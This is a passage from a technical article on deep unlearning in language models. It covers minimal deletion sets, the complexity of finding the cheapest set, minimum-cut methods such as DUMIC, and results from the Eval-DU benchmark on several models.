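When Wu and colleagues ran the algorithm on their invented families, it found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the target facts. Removing a single fact deeply could require deleting more than ten facts. They wanted many sets because their recall metric compares the facts removed in training with each set. An operator who only wants to delete a fact needs just one set, but can choose the one from the sample that does the least harm.

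Given enough seeds, the sampler can find every minimal deletion set. Take any such set, and let its closure be the facts it would leave in the model plus everything that follows from them. The target is outside this closure. Whenever BUILD has to break a rule application that yields a fact outside the closure, at least one of the facts the rule needs is also outside, since otherwise the yielded fact would be inside. If the random choice picks an outside fact every time, BUILD never deletes anything the chosen set would retain, so its result is contained in that set. The result is a deletion set, and no proper subset of a minimal deletion set is one, so the result must equal the chosen set.

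Some sets are much harder to hit than others, however. The variant with Nora has three minimal deletion sets, all of which include the target:

- The target and the marriage come up in 5 runs out of 8 on average.
- The target, Wyatt's father and the fact that Wyatt's sister is Nora come up in 2 out of 8.
- The target, Wyatt's father and Nora's father come up in 1 out of 8.

The chance that the sampler hasn't found the rarest set is still 26% after ten runs and 7% after twenty. The imbalance grows quickly when many derivations share a fact. Suppose ten derivations each consist of the same shared fact plus one fact of their own. The sampler returns the target and the ten separate facts in only about one run in 1,024, and the target and the shared fact in all the others. This suits an operator looking for small sets, but anyone who needs every set can't conclude much when new seeds stop producing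 new ones.

The wording of the rules also changes these odds, but not which sets are minimal. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* proves that two rule lists have the same minimal derivations of a target whenever they agree on which sets of facts imply it. In the original Camila example, replacing B → D and D → B with the single rule D ∧ A → k leaves the two minimal deletion sets unchanged. However, the sampler then returns {k, M, A} in three-quarters of runs instead of half, because it has two chances to pick A.

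An operator who wants a minimal set that includes a particular fact, perhaps because that fact is also sensitive, can construct one directly instead of trying random seeds. *Causal Explanations for Stratified Datalog* (2026) proves that a link in a network belongs to some minimal cut between two points exactly when it lies on a path from one to the other. The proof also gives a way to find such a cut. The operator keeps one path that runs through the link, deletes the chosen link and every link outside that path, and then prunes the set of deletions. Pruning can never restore the chosen link, because that would complete the path. The same method works with derivations instead of paths, so every fact that some derivation needs belongs to at least one minimal deletion set.

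### When rules or facts are missing

Everything above depends on the rule list. Suppose its author left out D → B. The program would treat {k, M, B} as a minimal deletion set and return it in about half of its runs, although anyone who knows what "wife" means can recover B from D and then infer the target from A and B. The other runs would return {k, M, A}, which also works under the full rules, but only by chance. If the author left out M → k instead, every run would fail. The minimal sets would be {k, A} and {k, B, D}, and both leave the model with the fact that Wyatt's mother is Camila, which restates the target. A check with the same incomplete list would pass all of these sets.

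DUMIC, Wang and colleagues' path-based method, needs no rule list, but a path that its search misses has the same effect as a missing rule. Their definition of deep unlearning accounts for missed paths by specifying the set of paths it covers. They note that repeating the search with varied answers from the model could uncover more paths, though this would take more computation. A missing rule is harder to find this way, because questioning the model about facts doesn't add rules to the list.

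An unnecessary rule does less damage than a missing one. Adding rules can only enlarge the closure, so a set that blocks the target under a long list also blocks it under any part of that list. But extra rules can force the operator to delete more true facts. An operator who thinks that nobody would trust the fallible rule B ∧ A → k can drop it and delete only {k, M}. Keeping the rule means also deleting either A or both B and D. Including a doubtful rule is safer than omitting it, but a list full of loose associations would make the program delete much of what the model knows about a person.

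Some evidence isn't covered by any rule about stored facts. In the families Wu and colleagues generated, each person has their father's surname if he is in the data, except that a woman occasionally takes her husband's. None of the 48 rules uses this pattern. After the operator has deleted {k, M, A}, the model still stores the fact that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. A question about Wyatt Ross includes his surname, so no deletion set can remove that clue. The shared surname doesn't prove that Xavier is Wyatt's father, but it makes him an obvious candidate.

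Premises that an outsider already knows, like the one about volcanic craters in the Mount Fuji example, also cannot be deleted, but the program can take them into account. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* divides facts into deletable facts and a fixed background. If the background alone implies the target, no deletion set exists. Otherwise, BUILD only has to avoid picking facts that follow from the background. It always has another choice, because if all of a rule's premises followed from the background, its conclusion would too.

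The search may also miss facts that the model holds. If it finds D but misses B, the program can still derive B from D and may list it for deletion, but then drops it from the final set because B isn't recorded as a fact the model holds. An operator can guard against this by running all three algorithms as if the model held everything in the closure, though some of the training will then target facts that the model never stored. This precaution doesn't help with a fact like M, which can't be derived from other facts under these rules and has to be found by the search.

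Rules with exceptions make the pruning step less reliable. Suppose the rule is that people live in the city where they work unless they commute by train. Nora lives and works in Leeds but takes a train across the city. While the model holds the fact about the train, it can't use the rule to derive where she lives. Deleting that fact lets the model derive her home, so a larger deletion set can expose the target. One pass of PRUNE may then leave unnecessary deletions, and restoring two facts together may be safe even when restoring either one alone is not. *Causal Explanations for Stratified Datalog* deals with such rules, where adding a fact can block a derivation, as can deleting one.

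Much the same happens if the operator replaces the rules with a judge, as Wei and colleagues do. BUILD can't run without rules, but PRUNE can, since it only requires a test of whether the retained facts support the target. It could start by deleting every supporting fact the search found, then use the judge to check whether each one can be restored. One pass is enough only if adding facts never lowers the judge's score. A language model may well give a lower score when the added fact is evidence against the target, so the operator would have to repeat the pass until no single fact can be restored. Even then, it might be safe to restore several facts together.

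## How hard it is to find the cheapest deletion set

A minimal deletion set contains no unnecessary facts, but a different set might block the target with far fewer deletions. An operator who wants to keep as much true knowledge as possible needs the cheapest deletion set, which has the fewest facts, or the lowest total weight if facts are weighted by importance. Some rules allow a fast method for finding it, while for others no known fast method always works.

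### Easy and hard versions of the task

To check a proposed deletion set, the program removes its facts, computes the deductive closure of the rest and looks for the target. With a fixed list of rules, this takes time polynomial in the number of facts n, for example proportional to n³, because each rule has a fixed number of variables and can apply in only polynomially many ways. Finding some minimal set also takes polynomial time, since BUILD and PRUNE repeat these steps a limited number of times. But they stop at whichever minimal set they reach, and there may be exponentially many others.

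Finding the smallest deletion set is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems, such as "Is there a deletion set with at most b facts?", for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a program may still solve many real cases quickly. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that in October 2026 OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the hypothesis that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. The refutation doesn't affect NP-hardness, but it removes support for claims that exact solutions need exponential time.

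### A reduction from vertex cover

To block the target, an operator must delete at least one fact from every derivation. Choosing these facts is a hitting set problem, which means finding the smallest or cheapest group of elements that includes at least one from each set in a collection. When every set has two elements, the problem is called vertex cover. If we draw the elements as points and the sets as lines between them, the goal is to find the smallest group of points that touches every line. Vertex cover is NP-complete, so translating every vertex cover problem into a deletion problem would show that finding the smallest deletion set is NP-hard.

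A single fixed rule is enough for the translation:

(S, m, X) ∧ (X, e, Y) ∧ (S, m, Y) → (S, r, S).

Suppose S is a club, m means "has member" and e means "is a friend of". The conclusion (S, r, S) then means that the club includes a pair of friends, with S repeated only because a triple needs an object. Any network of points and lines can be encoded this way. Each point becomes a member of the club, each line becomes a friendship, written in either direction, and (S, r, S) is the target.

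For example, a model might hold eleven facts: the target, the memberships of five people, and five friendships that link them in a ring, where 1 is a friend of 2, 2 of 3, 3 of 4, 4 of 5, and 5 of 1. Each friendship, together with the memberships of the two friends, gives one derivation of the target. Each membership is used in two of these five derivations and each friendship in one, so two deletions can break at most four. Deleting the memberships of 1, 3 and 4 breaks all five, because the remaining members, 2 and 5, are not friends. Counting the target itself, the smallest deletion set has four facts. The target and all five friendships also form a minimal deletion set, but it has six facts.

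The same reasoning works for any network. If a deletion set contains a friendship, the operator can instead delete the membership of one of the two friends, which breaks the same derivation and perhaps others. So there is always a smallest deletion set that contains only the target and some memberships, and the people whose memberships are deleted touch every line in the network. In the other direction, if a group of points touches every line, deleting the target and the memberships of those points gives a deletion set. A fast method for finding the smallest deletion set would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly.

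Wu and colleagues define recall as the share of a minimal deletion set that a method has removed, measured on the minimal set for which this share is highest. They write that finding that set "in general can be NP-hard" and cite a chapter on graph problems in Steven Skiena's textbook *The Algorithm Design Manual*, but they give no proof. Their appendix only shows that the sampling algorithm returns minimal sets. The reduction above can be used to prove the claim. If a method has removed only the target, it has removed exactly one fact from every minimal set, so its recall is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set, or 1/4 for the ring of friends. Anyone who could compute recall exactly would therefore know the size of the smallest deletion set. This makes the problem NP-hard in general, but it doesn't settle whether the problem is hard for their own 48 family rules.

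### When the cheapest set is a minimum cut

The problem becomes easy if the derivations are exactly the chains of facts that lead from the target's subject to its object in some graph. Apart from the target itself, the cheapest deletion set is then a minimum cut, which is the cheapest group of edges whose removal leaves no path from the subject to the object.

A program can find a minimum cut by computing a maximum flow. It treats each fact as a pipe whose capacity is the cost of deleting it, and sends as much water as possible from the subject to the object. All the water must pass through every cut, so no cut can cost less than the flow. The program keeps adding flow along routes with spare capacity, rerouting earlier flow where that helps. When no such route is left, the pipes from the points still reachable from the subject to the remaining points are full, and they form a cut that costs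 as much as the flow. *Resilience for Regular Path Queries* (Amarilli, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2024) cites recent algorithms whose running time is almost proportional to the size of the network.

This method never lists the derivations. In the earlier network with 30 stages, 120 facts and more than a billion routes, it finds that deleting the two facts at the start is enough, and that no deletion set is cheaper if all facts cost the same. One deletion can't be enough, because two of the routes share no fact.

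Wu and colleagues list ten family rules that conclude that B is A's child. A derivation under these rules starts at B, moves through any number of siblings and spouses, and ends with somebody whose parent is A. Every such chain is also a derivation, so with only these rules the cheapest deletion set would be a minimum cut. This no longer holds once other rules derive siblings from shared parents, because one fact about a parent can then be used at several points in a chain.

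### What a deletion costs

Wang and colleagues use a minimum cut in DUMIC. They weight each fact in the supporting subgraph by the model's calibrated confidence in it, then find the cut between the target's subject and object with the lowest total weight. For 100 Harry Potter targets on Qwen3.5-27B, the cuts removed 136 facts in addition to the targets, whereas deleting every supporting fact would have removed 516. On Gemma4-31B-Base, the counts were 132 and 539.

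Wang and colleagues describe a model's confidence in a fact as a proxy for how much is lost by removing it. This makes some sense, since a model would often get low-confidence facts wrong anyway. But confidence doesn't measure how useful a fact is. A model can have equal confidence in a character's job and the colour of their front door, although many more questions depend on the job.

The costs also fall in a narrow range, between 0.5 and 1. Wang and colleagues consider entropy limits of up to 1 bit for deciding whether the model holds a fact, which means that the right answer must have a probability above 0.5. Finding the cheapest cut is therefore close to finding the cut with the fewest facts. When the two differ, the cheapest cut may delete more facts. For example, deleting three facts with a confidence of 0.55 costs 1.65 in total, while deleting two facts with a confidence of 0.95 costs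 1.90.

A more basic problem is that adding up a separate score for each deleted fact ignores the other conclusions that deleting it removes. Database researchers have long studied how to choose stored facts to delete so that a given conclusion disappears, a problem they call deletion propagation. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which deleting a single fact removes the unwanted conclusion along with another conclusion, while deleting two different facts removes only the unwanted one. An operator would choose the first option to delete the fewest facts and the second to lose the fewest conclusions.

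### How a cut can delete too much

A minimum cut blocks every route between the two ends, including routes that don't support the target. Suppose the target is that Omar lives in Leeds, and the model holds four facts.

| Label | Fact | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | (Omar, studies at, the university) | 0.5 |
| e2 | (the university, requires students to live in, Leeds) | 0.9 |
| e3 | (Omar, works for, the university) | 0.9 |
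| e4 | (the university, requires staff to live in, Leeds) | 0.5 |

The only valid derivations are {e1, e2} and {e3, e4}. Deleting e1 and e4 breaks both and costs 1.0. The two remaining facts, that Omar works for the university and that its students must live in Leeds, don't show where he lives. But they still form a route from Omar to Leeds, so a cut has to break that route too. It must contain either both facts that link Omar to the university or both that link the university to Leeds, which costs 1.4 either way.

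The set {e1, e4} would satisfy Wang and colleagues' definition of deep unlearning, which only requires that every verified path lose a fact. The cut always meets this requirement, but it can remove true knowledge unnecessarily.

In this example, the program can solve the problem with a network that splits the university into two points, one for where Omar studies and one for where he works. The fact e1 leads to the first point and e2 leaves from it, while e3 and e4 do the same for the second. This removes the false route, so the cheapest cut is now {e1, e4}. Amarilli and colleagues prove that a construction like this works for every "local" set of patterns. A set is local if the first relation, the last relation and each pair of neighbouring relations are enough to tell whether a chain counts.

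The construction fails if both kinds of derivation share a fact in the middle. Suppose Omar studies at and works for various departments, each department is part of a university, and the universities have separate residence rules for students and staff. The patterns are now

- studies at, part of, requires students to live in
- works for, part of, requires staff to live in

A fact such as "the history department is part of the university" serves both patterns. If the program splits the points again, this fact becomes two edges, and a cut may count its cost twice. If the program doesn't split them, the false routes return. Amarilli and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for two patterns of this form. Their proof allows a chain to start and end anywhere, whereas a target fixes both ends, but the result still holds here if facts have costs. The relations at the start and end occur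 nowhere else, so one can merge all the starting points into one subject and all the end points into one object, and add up the costs of facts that become identical.

DUMIC's cut therefore replaces a problem that can be NP-hard with an easy one, at the price of some extra deletions.

### Which rules are easy

For many kinds of rules, database researchers have worked out whether the smallest deletion set is easy to find. They usually study resilience, the smallest number of facts whose deletion changes the answer to a yes-or-no question from yes to no. To apply their results to a target, one substitutes its subject and object into the rule, and the rule's left-hand side becomes the question. For Camila and Wyatt, the question is whether anyone is both Camila's husband and Wyatt's father.

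Buneman, Khanna and Tan proved the first results on the difficulty of deletion propagation in 2002, as Freire and colleagues recount. If a rule's conclusion names every entity on its left-hand side, the problem is easy, because the rule gives only one derivation of each target and the operator can block it by deleting any one of its facts. If the conclusion leaves out an entity, as the rule about Camila leaves out Xavier, a target may have many derivations, and the problem is NP-complete in general. But it is still easy for many individual rules that leave out an entity.

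Freire and colleagues found the exact boundary for single rules that use each relation only once. An easy example is a rule whose facts one can arrange in a line so that the facts mentioning any given entity stand next to each other. A chain of different relations has this form, and a minimum cut solves it. A hard example is a rule that looks for any three entities in a triangle,

R(x, y) ∧ S(y, z) ∧ T(z, x),

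where R(x, y) means that relation R holds between x and y. Freire and colleagues call the structure behind this a triad: three facts in the rule such that any two of them are connected through shared variables that don't occur in the third. They first set aside facts that nobody needs to delete because deleting another fact in the rule always does at least as much. If a triad remains, the problem is NP-complete, and otherwise it takes polynomial time.

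Rules that use a relation twice can be hard even without a triad. Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2019) show this in *New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries* for the question R(x) ∧ S(x, y) ∧ R(y), which has the same form as the rule about the club. The repeated relation makes the problem hard. If the rule required one friend to be a member of the club and the other to be an employee, each derivation would be a chain from the club to a member, to an employee and back to the club, and a minimum cut would solve the problem. But when both friends have to be members, the same membership can start one chain and end another, so one membership corresponds to two edges in the network.

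The same paper proves that the deletion problem is NP-complete for R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z), which holds when one R fact ends at the entity where another begins. The problem becomes easy when the target names the entities at both ends, x and z. If no fact links an entity to itself, each possible middle entity y has its own pair of facts, and the operator deletes the cheaper fact of each pair. An operator should therefore substitute the target's names into a rule before looking up whether it is hard.

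Amarilli and colleagues extend these results to patterns of chains. In a finite list of patterns, any pattern that contains a shorter one from the list can be dropped. If a remaining pattern repeats a relation, and chains can start and end anywhere, the problem is NP-hard. When chains can have any length, repetition doesn't always make the problem hard. For example, the pattern "one a, any number of x, one b" gives the ordinary minimum cut problem.

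For some kinds of rules, researchers have also proved that every case is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. *The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries* (2026) proves this for questions that use a single relation between two entities, when each fact is weighted by how undesirable it is to delete. Amarilli and colleagues mention questions that are easy when all facts have the same weight but NP-complete when the weights differ. Freire and colleagues (2015) report that declaring one kind of fact undeletable can make an easy problem hard or a hard one easy. This applies to background knowledge that an outsider already has, since the operator can't delete it.

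### Several targets at once

Operators often have to remove many facts, and that can be hard even if each fact is easy to remove on its own. Suppose the rule is that two members of a club know each other:

(S, m, X) ∧ (S, m, Y) → (X, r, Y).

Suppose the five people from the ring share only one club. An operator can then remove the fact that 1 knows 2 by deleting it and either person's membership. If the targets are that 1 knows 2, 2 knows 3, 3 knows 4, 4 knows 5, and 5 knows 1, the operator has to delete at least one membership from each pair. This is the vertex cover problem again, and the answer is again three memberships. With enough people and targets, the problem can represent any network, so it is NP-hard.

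Cong, Fan and Geerts found the same jump in difficulty in databases. They identified a condition called key preservation that makes it easy to delete one conclusion, and showed that deleting several remains intractable even when it holds, as *Aggregated Deletion Propagation for Counting Conjunctive Query Answers* (2020) reports. Letting the operator choose which conclusions to delete doesn't help either. *Generalized Deletion Propagation on Counting Conjunctive Query Answers* (2019) considers chains of two facts, where a minimum cut removes any one given conclusion, but finding the cheapest way to remove a required number of conclusions is NP-hard.

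DUMIC avoids the difficulty by computing a separate cut for each target and combining the results, but the combined set can cost more than necessary. Suppose one target's only derivation is {a, c} and another's is {b, c}, where a and b cost 0.5 each to delete and c costs 0.9. Separate cuts would delete a and b, for a total of 1.0, but deleting c alone would break both derivations for 0.9.

### Approximate and exact methods

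Before searching for the cheapest set, a program can often shrink the problem using two simplifications for hitting sets that Amarilli and colleagues describe. If one derivation contains all the facts of another, the program can drop the larger one, because any set that breaks the smaller one also breaks the larger. If every derivation that contains one fact also contains another, the program never needs to delete the former, because deleting the latter breaks all the same derivations. When facts have costs, this second simplification is safe only if the fact that remains a candidate for deletion costs no more than the one ruled out.

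In the Camila example, the facts B and D appear only together with A, so the program can ignore them, which leaves {k, M, A} as the smallest deletion set. In the ring of friends, the same step removes the friendships but can't remove anything else, because no membership always appears alongside another.

For problems that stay large, the simplest option is a greedy method, which repeatedly deletes the fact that breaks the most remaining derivations per unit of cost. It can miss the cheapest set. Suppose there are six derivations and three facts of equal cost. Fact a is in three of the derivations, fact b is in the other three, and fact g is in two from each group. The greedy method deletes g first, since it breaks four derivations, and then needs two more deletions, although deleting a and b alone would have been enough. With n derivations, the greedy result costs at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 +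 ... + 1/n times as much as the cheapest set. This factor is about 3.6 for 20 derivations and grows only logarithmically with n.

A different method gives a better guarantee when derivations are short. The program finds any intact derivation, deletes all of its facts and repeats until the target is underivable. The derivations it picks share no facts, so every deletion set must contain at least one fact from each. If no derivation has more than d facts, the result is at most d times as large as the smallest set. In the ring, with the friendships set aside, d is 2. The program might delete the memberships of 1 and 2, then those of 3 and 4, which is one more fact than necessary. PRUNE then puts one of them back. When facts have different costs, the program instead lowers the remaining cost of every fact in the intact derivation by the same amount until at least one reaches zero, and deletes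 only the facts that do. The total cost of the result is still at most d times the minimum.

These guarantees concern the cost of the deleted facts. Approximation may also fail when the aim is to save as many other conclusions as possible. *Aggregated Deletion Propagation for Counting Conjunctive Query Answers* describes results by Kimelfeld, Vondrák and Williams that classify rules by how hard this aim is. Some rules allow an exact solution in polynomial time, others an approximation within a constant factor, and for the rest even approximation is intractable.

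An operator who wants the exact answer can use integer programming. Each fact f gets a variable x_f, which is 1 if the operator deletes the fact and 0 otherwise. With c_f as the cost of fact f, the program minimises

Σ c_f x_f, subject to Σ x_f ≥ 1 over the facts f in each derivation.

For Omar, the conditions are x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1, and the solver returns e1 and e4 at a cost of 1.0. Solvers often start from a relaxed version that also allows fractions, which can be solved in polynomial time and gives a lower bound on the cost. In the ring, the relaxed version sets each membership's variable to 1/2, for a total of 2.5. The true answer is a whole number, so it must be at least 3. Amarilli and colleagues cite work by Makhija and Gatterbauer that uses integer programming for resilience and identifies cases where the relaxed version gives the exact answer.

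If there are too many derivations to list, the program can start with a few of them. It solves this smaller problem and checks whether the closure of the remaining facts still contains the target. If it does, the program traces one intact derivation, adds it to the conditions and solves again. Once the closure no longer contains the target, the current set is the cheapest possible, because no set that satisfies all the conditions can be cheaper than the best solution to only some of them. In the worst case this takes very many rounds.

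DUMIC's problems are much smaller than that. Its search usually keeps so few paths that an integer program for one target would have only about 20 conditions. A solver should handle that easily and would avoid the extra deletions that come from cutting routes that don't support the target.

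## What happens when only the target fact is unlearned

An operator could skip the search for supporting facts and train the model to forget only the target. This training is imprecise, so it usually damages other facts too. This unintended loss, called spillover, might happen to destroy enough supporting facts to block the deduction. Wu and colleagues tested to what extent it does, and how much unrelated knowledge the model loses.

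### The Eval-DU benchmark

They ran the test on the invented families from the Camila example, a benchmark first called EDU-RELAT and later renamed Eval-DU. A program generated 100 people across four generations, with one to four children per couple. The 400 family facts use eleven relations, such as father, wife and niece, and the 300 biographical facts give each person's birth year, birthplace and job. The details are fairly realistic. For example, a child's birth year depends on the mother's, and most children share a parent's birthplace.

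Existing models contain no facts about these people, so Wu and colleagues first trained each model on all the facts, repeating them 10 or 15 times to make sure it memorised them. Each fact is a question with a short answer. For the fact about Camila's child, the question is "Who is Wyatt Ross to Camila Flores?" and the answer is "Child". After unlearning, they can ask every question again and treat the facts the model gets wrong as removed. These removed facts are the set U from the definition of deep unlearning.

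These questions name both people and have only eleven possible answers, so a damaged model could get some of them right by guessing, especially if it guesses "child", "father" or "mother", the three most common relations. An outsider who didn't know the name of Camila's child would have to try the question with other names, but that takes at most 99 attempts in a world of 100 people.

Wu and colleagues chose five targets for each of the eleven relations, or 55 in total. They unlearned each target separately, always starting from the fully trained model. The forget set contained only that fact, so any supporting fact that disappeared did so through spillover.

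### Recall and accuracy

Two scores describe the outcome. Recall is the largest share of any minimal deletion set that the training removed:

Recall(U) = max |U ∩ S| / |S|, taken over all minimal deletion sets S.

Accuracy then uses the set with the highest share, S*, and measures how many of the facts outside it the model kept:

Accuracy(U) = |(K ∖ S*) ∖ U| / |K ∖ S*|.

A method that removes exactly one minimal deletion set scores 1 on both metrics, but accuracy doesn't count the true facts in that set as a loss.

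In the Camila example, the model holds five facts: Camila's child is Wyatt (k, the target), Wyatt's mother is Camila (M), Wyatt's father is Xavier (A), Camila's husband is Xavier (B), and Xavier's wife is Camila (D). The minimal deletion sets are {k, M, A} and {k, M, B, D}. The scores for different removals are as follows.

| Facts removed | Recall | Accuracy | Does the target still follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
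| k | 0.33 | 1 | Yes |
| k, M | 0.67 | 1 | Yes |
| k, M, B | 0.75 | 1 | Yes |
| k, M, A | 1 | 1 | No |
| k, M, B, D | 1 | 1 | No |
| k, M, A, B | 1 | 0.5 | No |

If the operator removes k, M and B, the target still follows from A and D, so an outsider learns just as much as if the operator had removed only k. The removal still scores well, with a recall of 0.75 and perfect accuracy.

Any recall below 1 means that the target still follows from the facts that remain. If U were a deletion set, pruning it would leave a minimal deletion set that lies entirely inside U, and recall on that set would be 1. Recall therefore measures how much of a minimal deletion set a method has removed, but removing only part of one gives no protection against somebody who can make every deduction. Average recall also doesn't show how many targets were deeply unlearned. An average of 0.8 could mean that the method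 deeply unlearned 80% of the targets and removed almost nothing for the rest, or that it reached 0.8 on every target and deeply unlearned none.

Recall also depends on how many minimal deletion sets the sampler has found. Wu and colleagues can't be sure of finding them all, and the maximum over some of the sets can't exceed the maximum over all of them, so the recall they compute is a lower bound. Suppose the sampler had found only {k, M, A}, and a method removed {k, M, B, D}. The method would have succeeded without any unnecessary deletions, but its computed recall would be 0.67. Its computed accuracy would be 0 instead of 1, because it removed both facts outside {k, M, A}. Errors in accuracy are much smaller in the full benchmark, where a deletion set of ten facts is less than 2% of the total, but errors in recall may not be.

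A direct test needs no sampling, because the program only has to check whether the target is in the deductive closure of the facts the model still answers correctly. If it isn't, the true recall is 1, regardless of the sampler's result.

In a 2025 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues added a measure of success, Success-DU, alongside recall and accuracy. They also added a test on MQuAKE, a collection of questions about real people and places that require combining several facts. The deductions in this test take a single step, while those in Eval-DU can take several. If two facts imply the target in one step and nothing else does, a minimal deletion set contains the target and one of those two facts, so removing the target alone gives a recall of 0.5. Wu and colleagues still conclude that current methods either leave the target deducible or remove too many unrelated facts.

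### Results on four language models

The 2024 experiments covered four models that are small and old by 2026 standards: GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion), Llama2-7b (7 billion) and Llama3-8b (8 billion). Wu and colleagues ran gradient ascent, NPO, the task vector method and Who's Harry Potter on each model at several strengths. Strength is the number of training steps for gradient ascent and NPO, and the multiplier α for the other two.

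They then asked how much accuracy was left once recall had reached at least 0.8. These are the averages over the 55 targets:

| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both scores. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b came closest, with an accuracy of 0.77. The threshold is arbitrary, and this result would have passed a slightly lower one, but an accuracy of 0.77 still means that the model lost about 160 other facts when it unlearned who one woman's child is. Since a recall of 0.8 isn't enough to block the deduction, deep unlearning would often remove even more of the other facts.

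Wu and colleagues also measured recall while accuracy stayed at 0.8 or above. Gradient ascent reached 0.75 on Llama2-7b and 0.73 on Llama3-8b, and the task vector method reached 0.58 and 0.48. NPO reached 0.70 on Llama2-7b but only 0.44 on Llama3-8b, even though it had the best accuracy on that model in the table. Coarse settings may explain some of this, because they tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps on the Llama models, and the damage could jump from too little at one setting to too much at the next. A finer search might find somewhat better trade-offs for every method.

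Who's Harry Potter failed for a different reason. It suppresses only the words that become more likely when a copy of the model is overfitted to the target. Training the copy to answer "Child" doesn't cause the method to suppress "Husband" as the answer to another question. Recall therefore plateaued at a low level, even when Wu and colleagues set α to 100 million.

Superficial unlearning, which removes only the target fact, was much easier. Gradient ascent could do it without a significant loss of accuracy. But if each minimal deletion set has ten facts, removing the target alone gives a recall of only 0.1. An operator who checks only the target and general performance would still consider the unlearning a success.

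### Which facts the spillover reaches

The training did more damage to family facts than to biographical ones. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two Llama models, they kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the targets also being family relationships, which makes other family facts closer to them.

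This raises the question of whether the training singled out the supporting facts or just damaged family facts in general. A rough calculation suggests that general damage could produce much of the recall. Suppose nine separate pairs of family facts each imply the target. A minimal deletion set then contains ten facts: the target and one fact from each pair. If the training removes the target and a random 40% of the other family facts, the chance that a given pair loses at least one fact is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The expected recall is

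(1 + 9 × 0.64) / 10 ≈ 0.68.

Real derivations overlap, so the figure will vary by target, but a method could score well above 0.5 without preferentially deleting the facts that matter. A comparison with random deletion of family facts would show how much of the measured recall exceeds chance.

Gradient ascent, NPO and the task vector method generally kept more accuracy on the two larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts relate, so that forgetting one fact carries over to the facts that imply it. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. The task vector method's recall at an accuracy of 0.8 or more was 0.61 on GPT2-XL, higher than on either Llama model. Llama3-8b also did worse than the slightly smaller Llama2-7b on several scores. The gradient ascent and NPO experiments used twice the learning rate on the two smaller models, which may have caused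 some of the extra damage. The models also differ in family and training data.

### How the training texts affect later unlearning

The family facts in Eval-DU resemble the targets in both subject and wording, since all the family questions ask who one person is to another. The 2024 results can't show which similarity matters more. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models the same facts in different written forms and then applied the same unlearning methods to each version.

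They used two extended benchmarks. Eval-DU+ adds paraphrases and longer passages to Eval-DU, in which they count 862 facts, while the 2024 paper gives 700. TOFU+ adds the same to TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs about each. They tested Llama2-7B and Gemma2-2B, and ran additional tests on Qwen3-4B. The main unlearning methods were gradient ascent and the task vector method.

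Here the forget set held many facts at once, each described in one or three wordings that the model had not seen in training. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri measured what the model still knew by the average probability it gave to the correct completion of another unseen description. This makes it harder for a method to score well by suppressing one particular sentence.

Each result is the area under a curve. The curve shows how much of the other knowledge remains as the unlearning gets stronger and the target knowledge shrinks, adjusted for different starting levels. An area of 1 would mean the model lost all the target knowledge before it lost anything else. An area of 0.5 means both disappeared at the same rate, so the method wasn't selective.

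Even an area of 0.6 is a weak result. If x is the share of target knowledge that remains and y is the share of other knowledge that remains, the curve y = x^(2/3), for example, has an area of 0.6 under it. On this curve, a model that has lost 80% of the target knowledge (x = 0.2) has also lost about two-thirds of the knowledge it was supposed to keep (y ≈ 0.34).

The first experiments varied how many paraphrases of a fact the model learned from. It might learn the fact from the single sentence "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", or from three differently worded versions. More versions could plausibly make the fact harder to remove by fixing it more firmly in the model. They could also make it easier to remove by leading the model to store the fact in a more orderly way, separate from the words of any one sentence.

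Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri found that unlearning got harder when only the facts to forget appeared in three differently worded versions during training, and easier when only the facts to keep did. Unlearning also worked better when all facts had three versions than when all had one, so the benefit of paraphrasing the facts to keep seems to outweigh the harm of paraphrasing the facts to forget. However, training on three versions also repeats each fact more often, so these comparisons don't cleanly separate the effect of varied wording from the effect of repetition.

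Mixing facts in one passage mattered more. In this part of the study, the models learned from paragraphs such as a short biography of Richard Perry that gave his birth year, birthplace, job, wife and children. When the forget set contained only one or a few facts from each paragraph, the area was close to 0.5 for every combination of model, benchmark and method except gradient ascent on Llama2-7B with TOFU+. When the models had learned the same facts from separate texts, also with three versions of each, the area was generally around 0.6 or higher.

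Unlearning improved when the forget set covered whole paragraphs, as it might if someone asked for their entire record to be deleted. It also improved when each fact had its own sentence, even if the facts to forget and the facts to keep shared a paragraph. In their main experiments, the researchers tested the second arrangement only on Eval-DU+.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that shared wording ties the facts together during training, so that changing one also changes the others. They cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that a model trained on paraphrased biographies can store all the facts about a person in its internal representation of the person's name. If so, unlearning Richard Perry's birth year may also disturb the model's memory of who his wife is. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri didn't examine the models' internals, so this remains a hypothesis.

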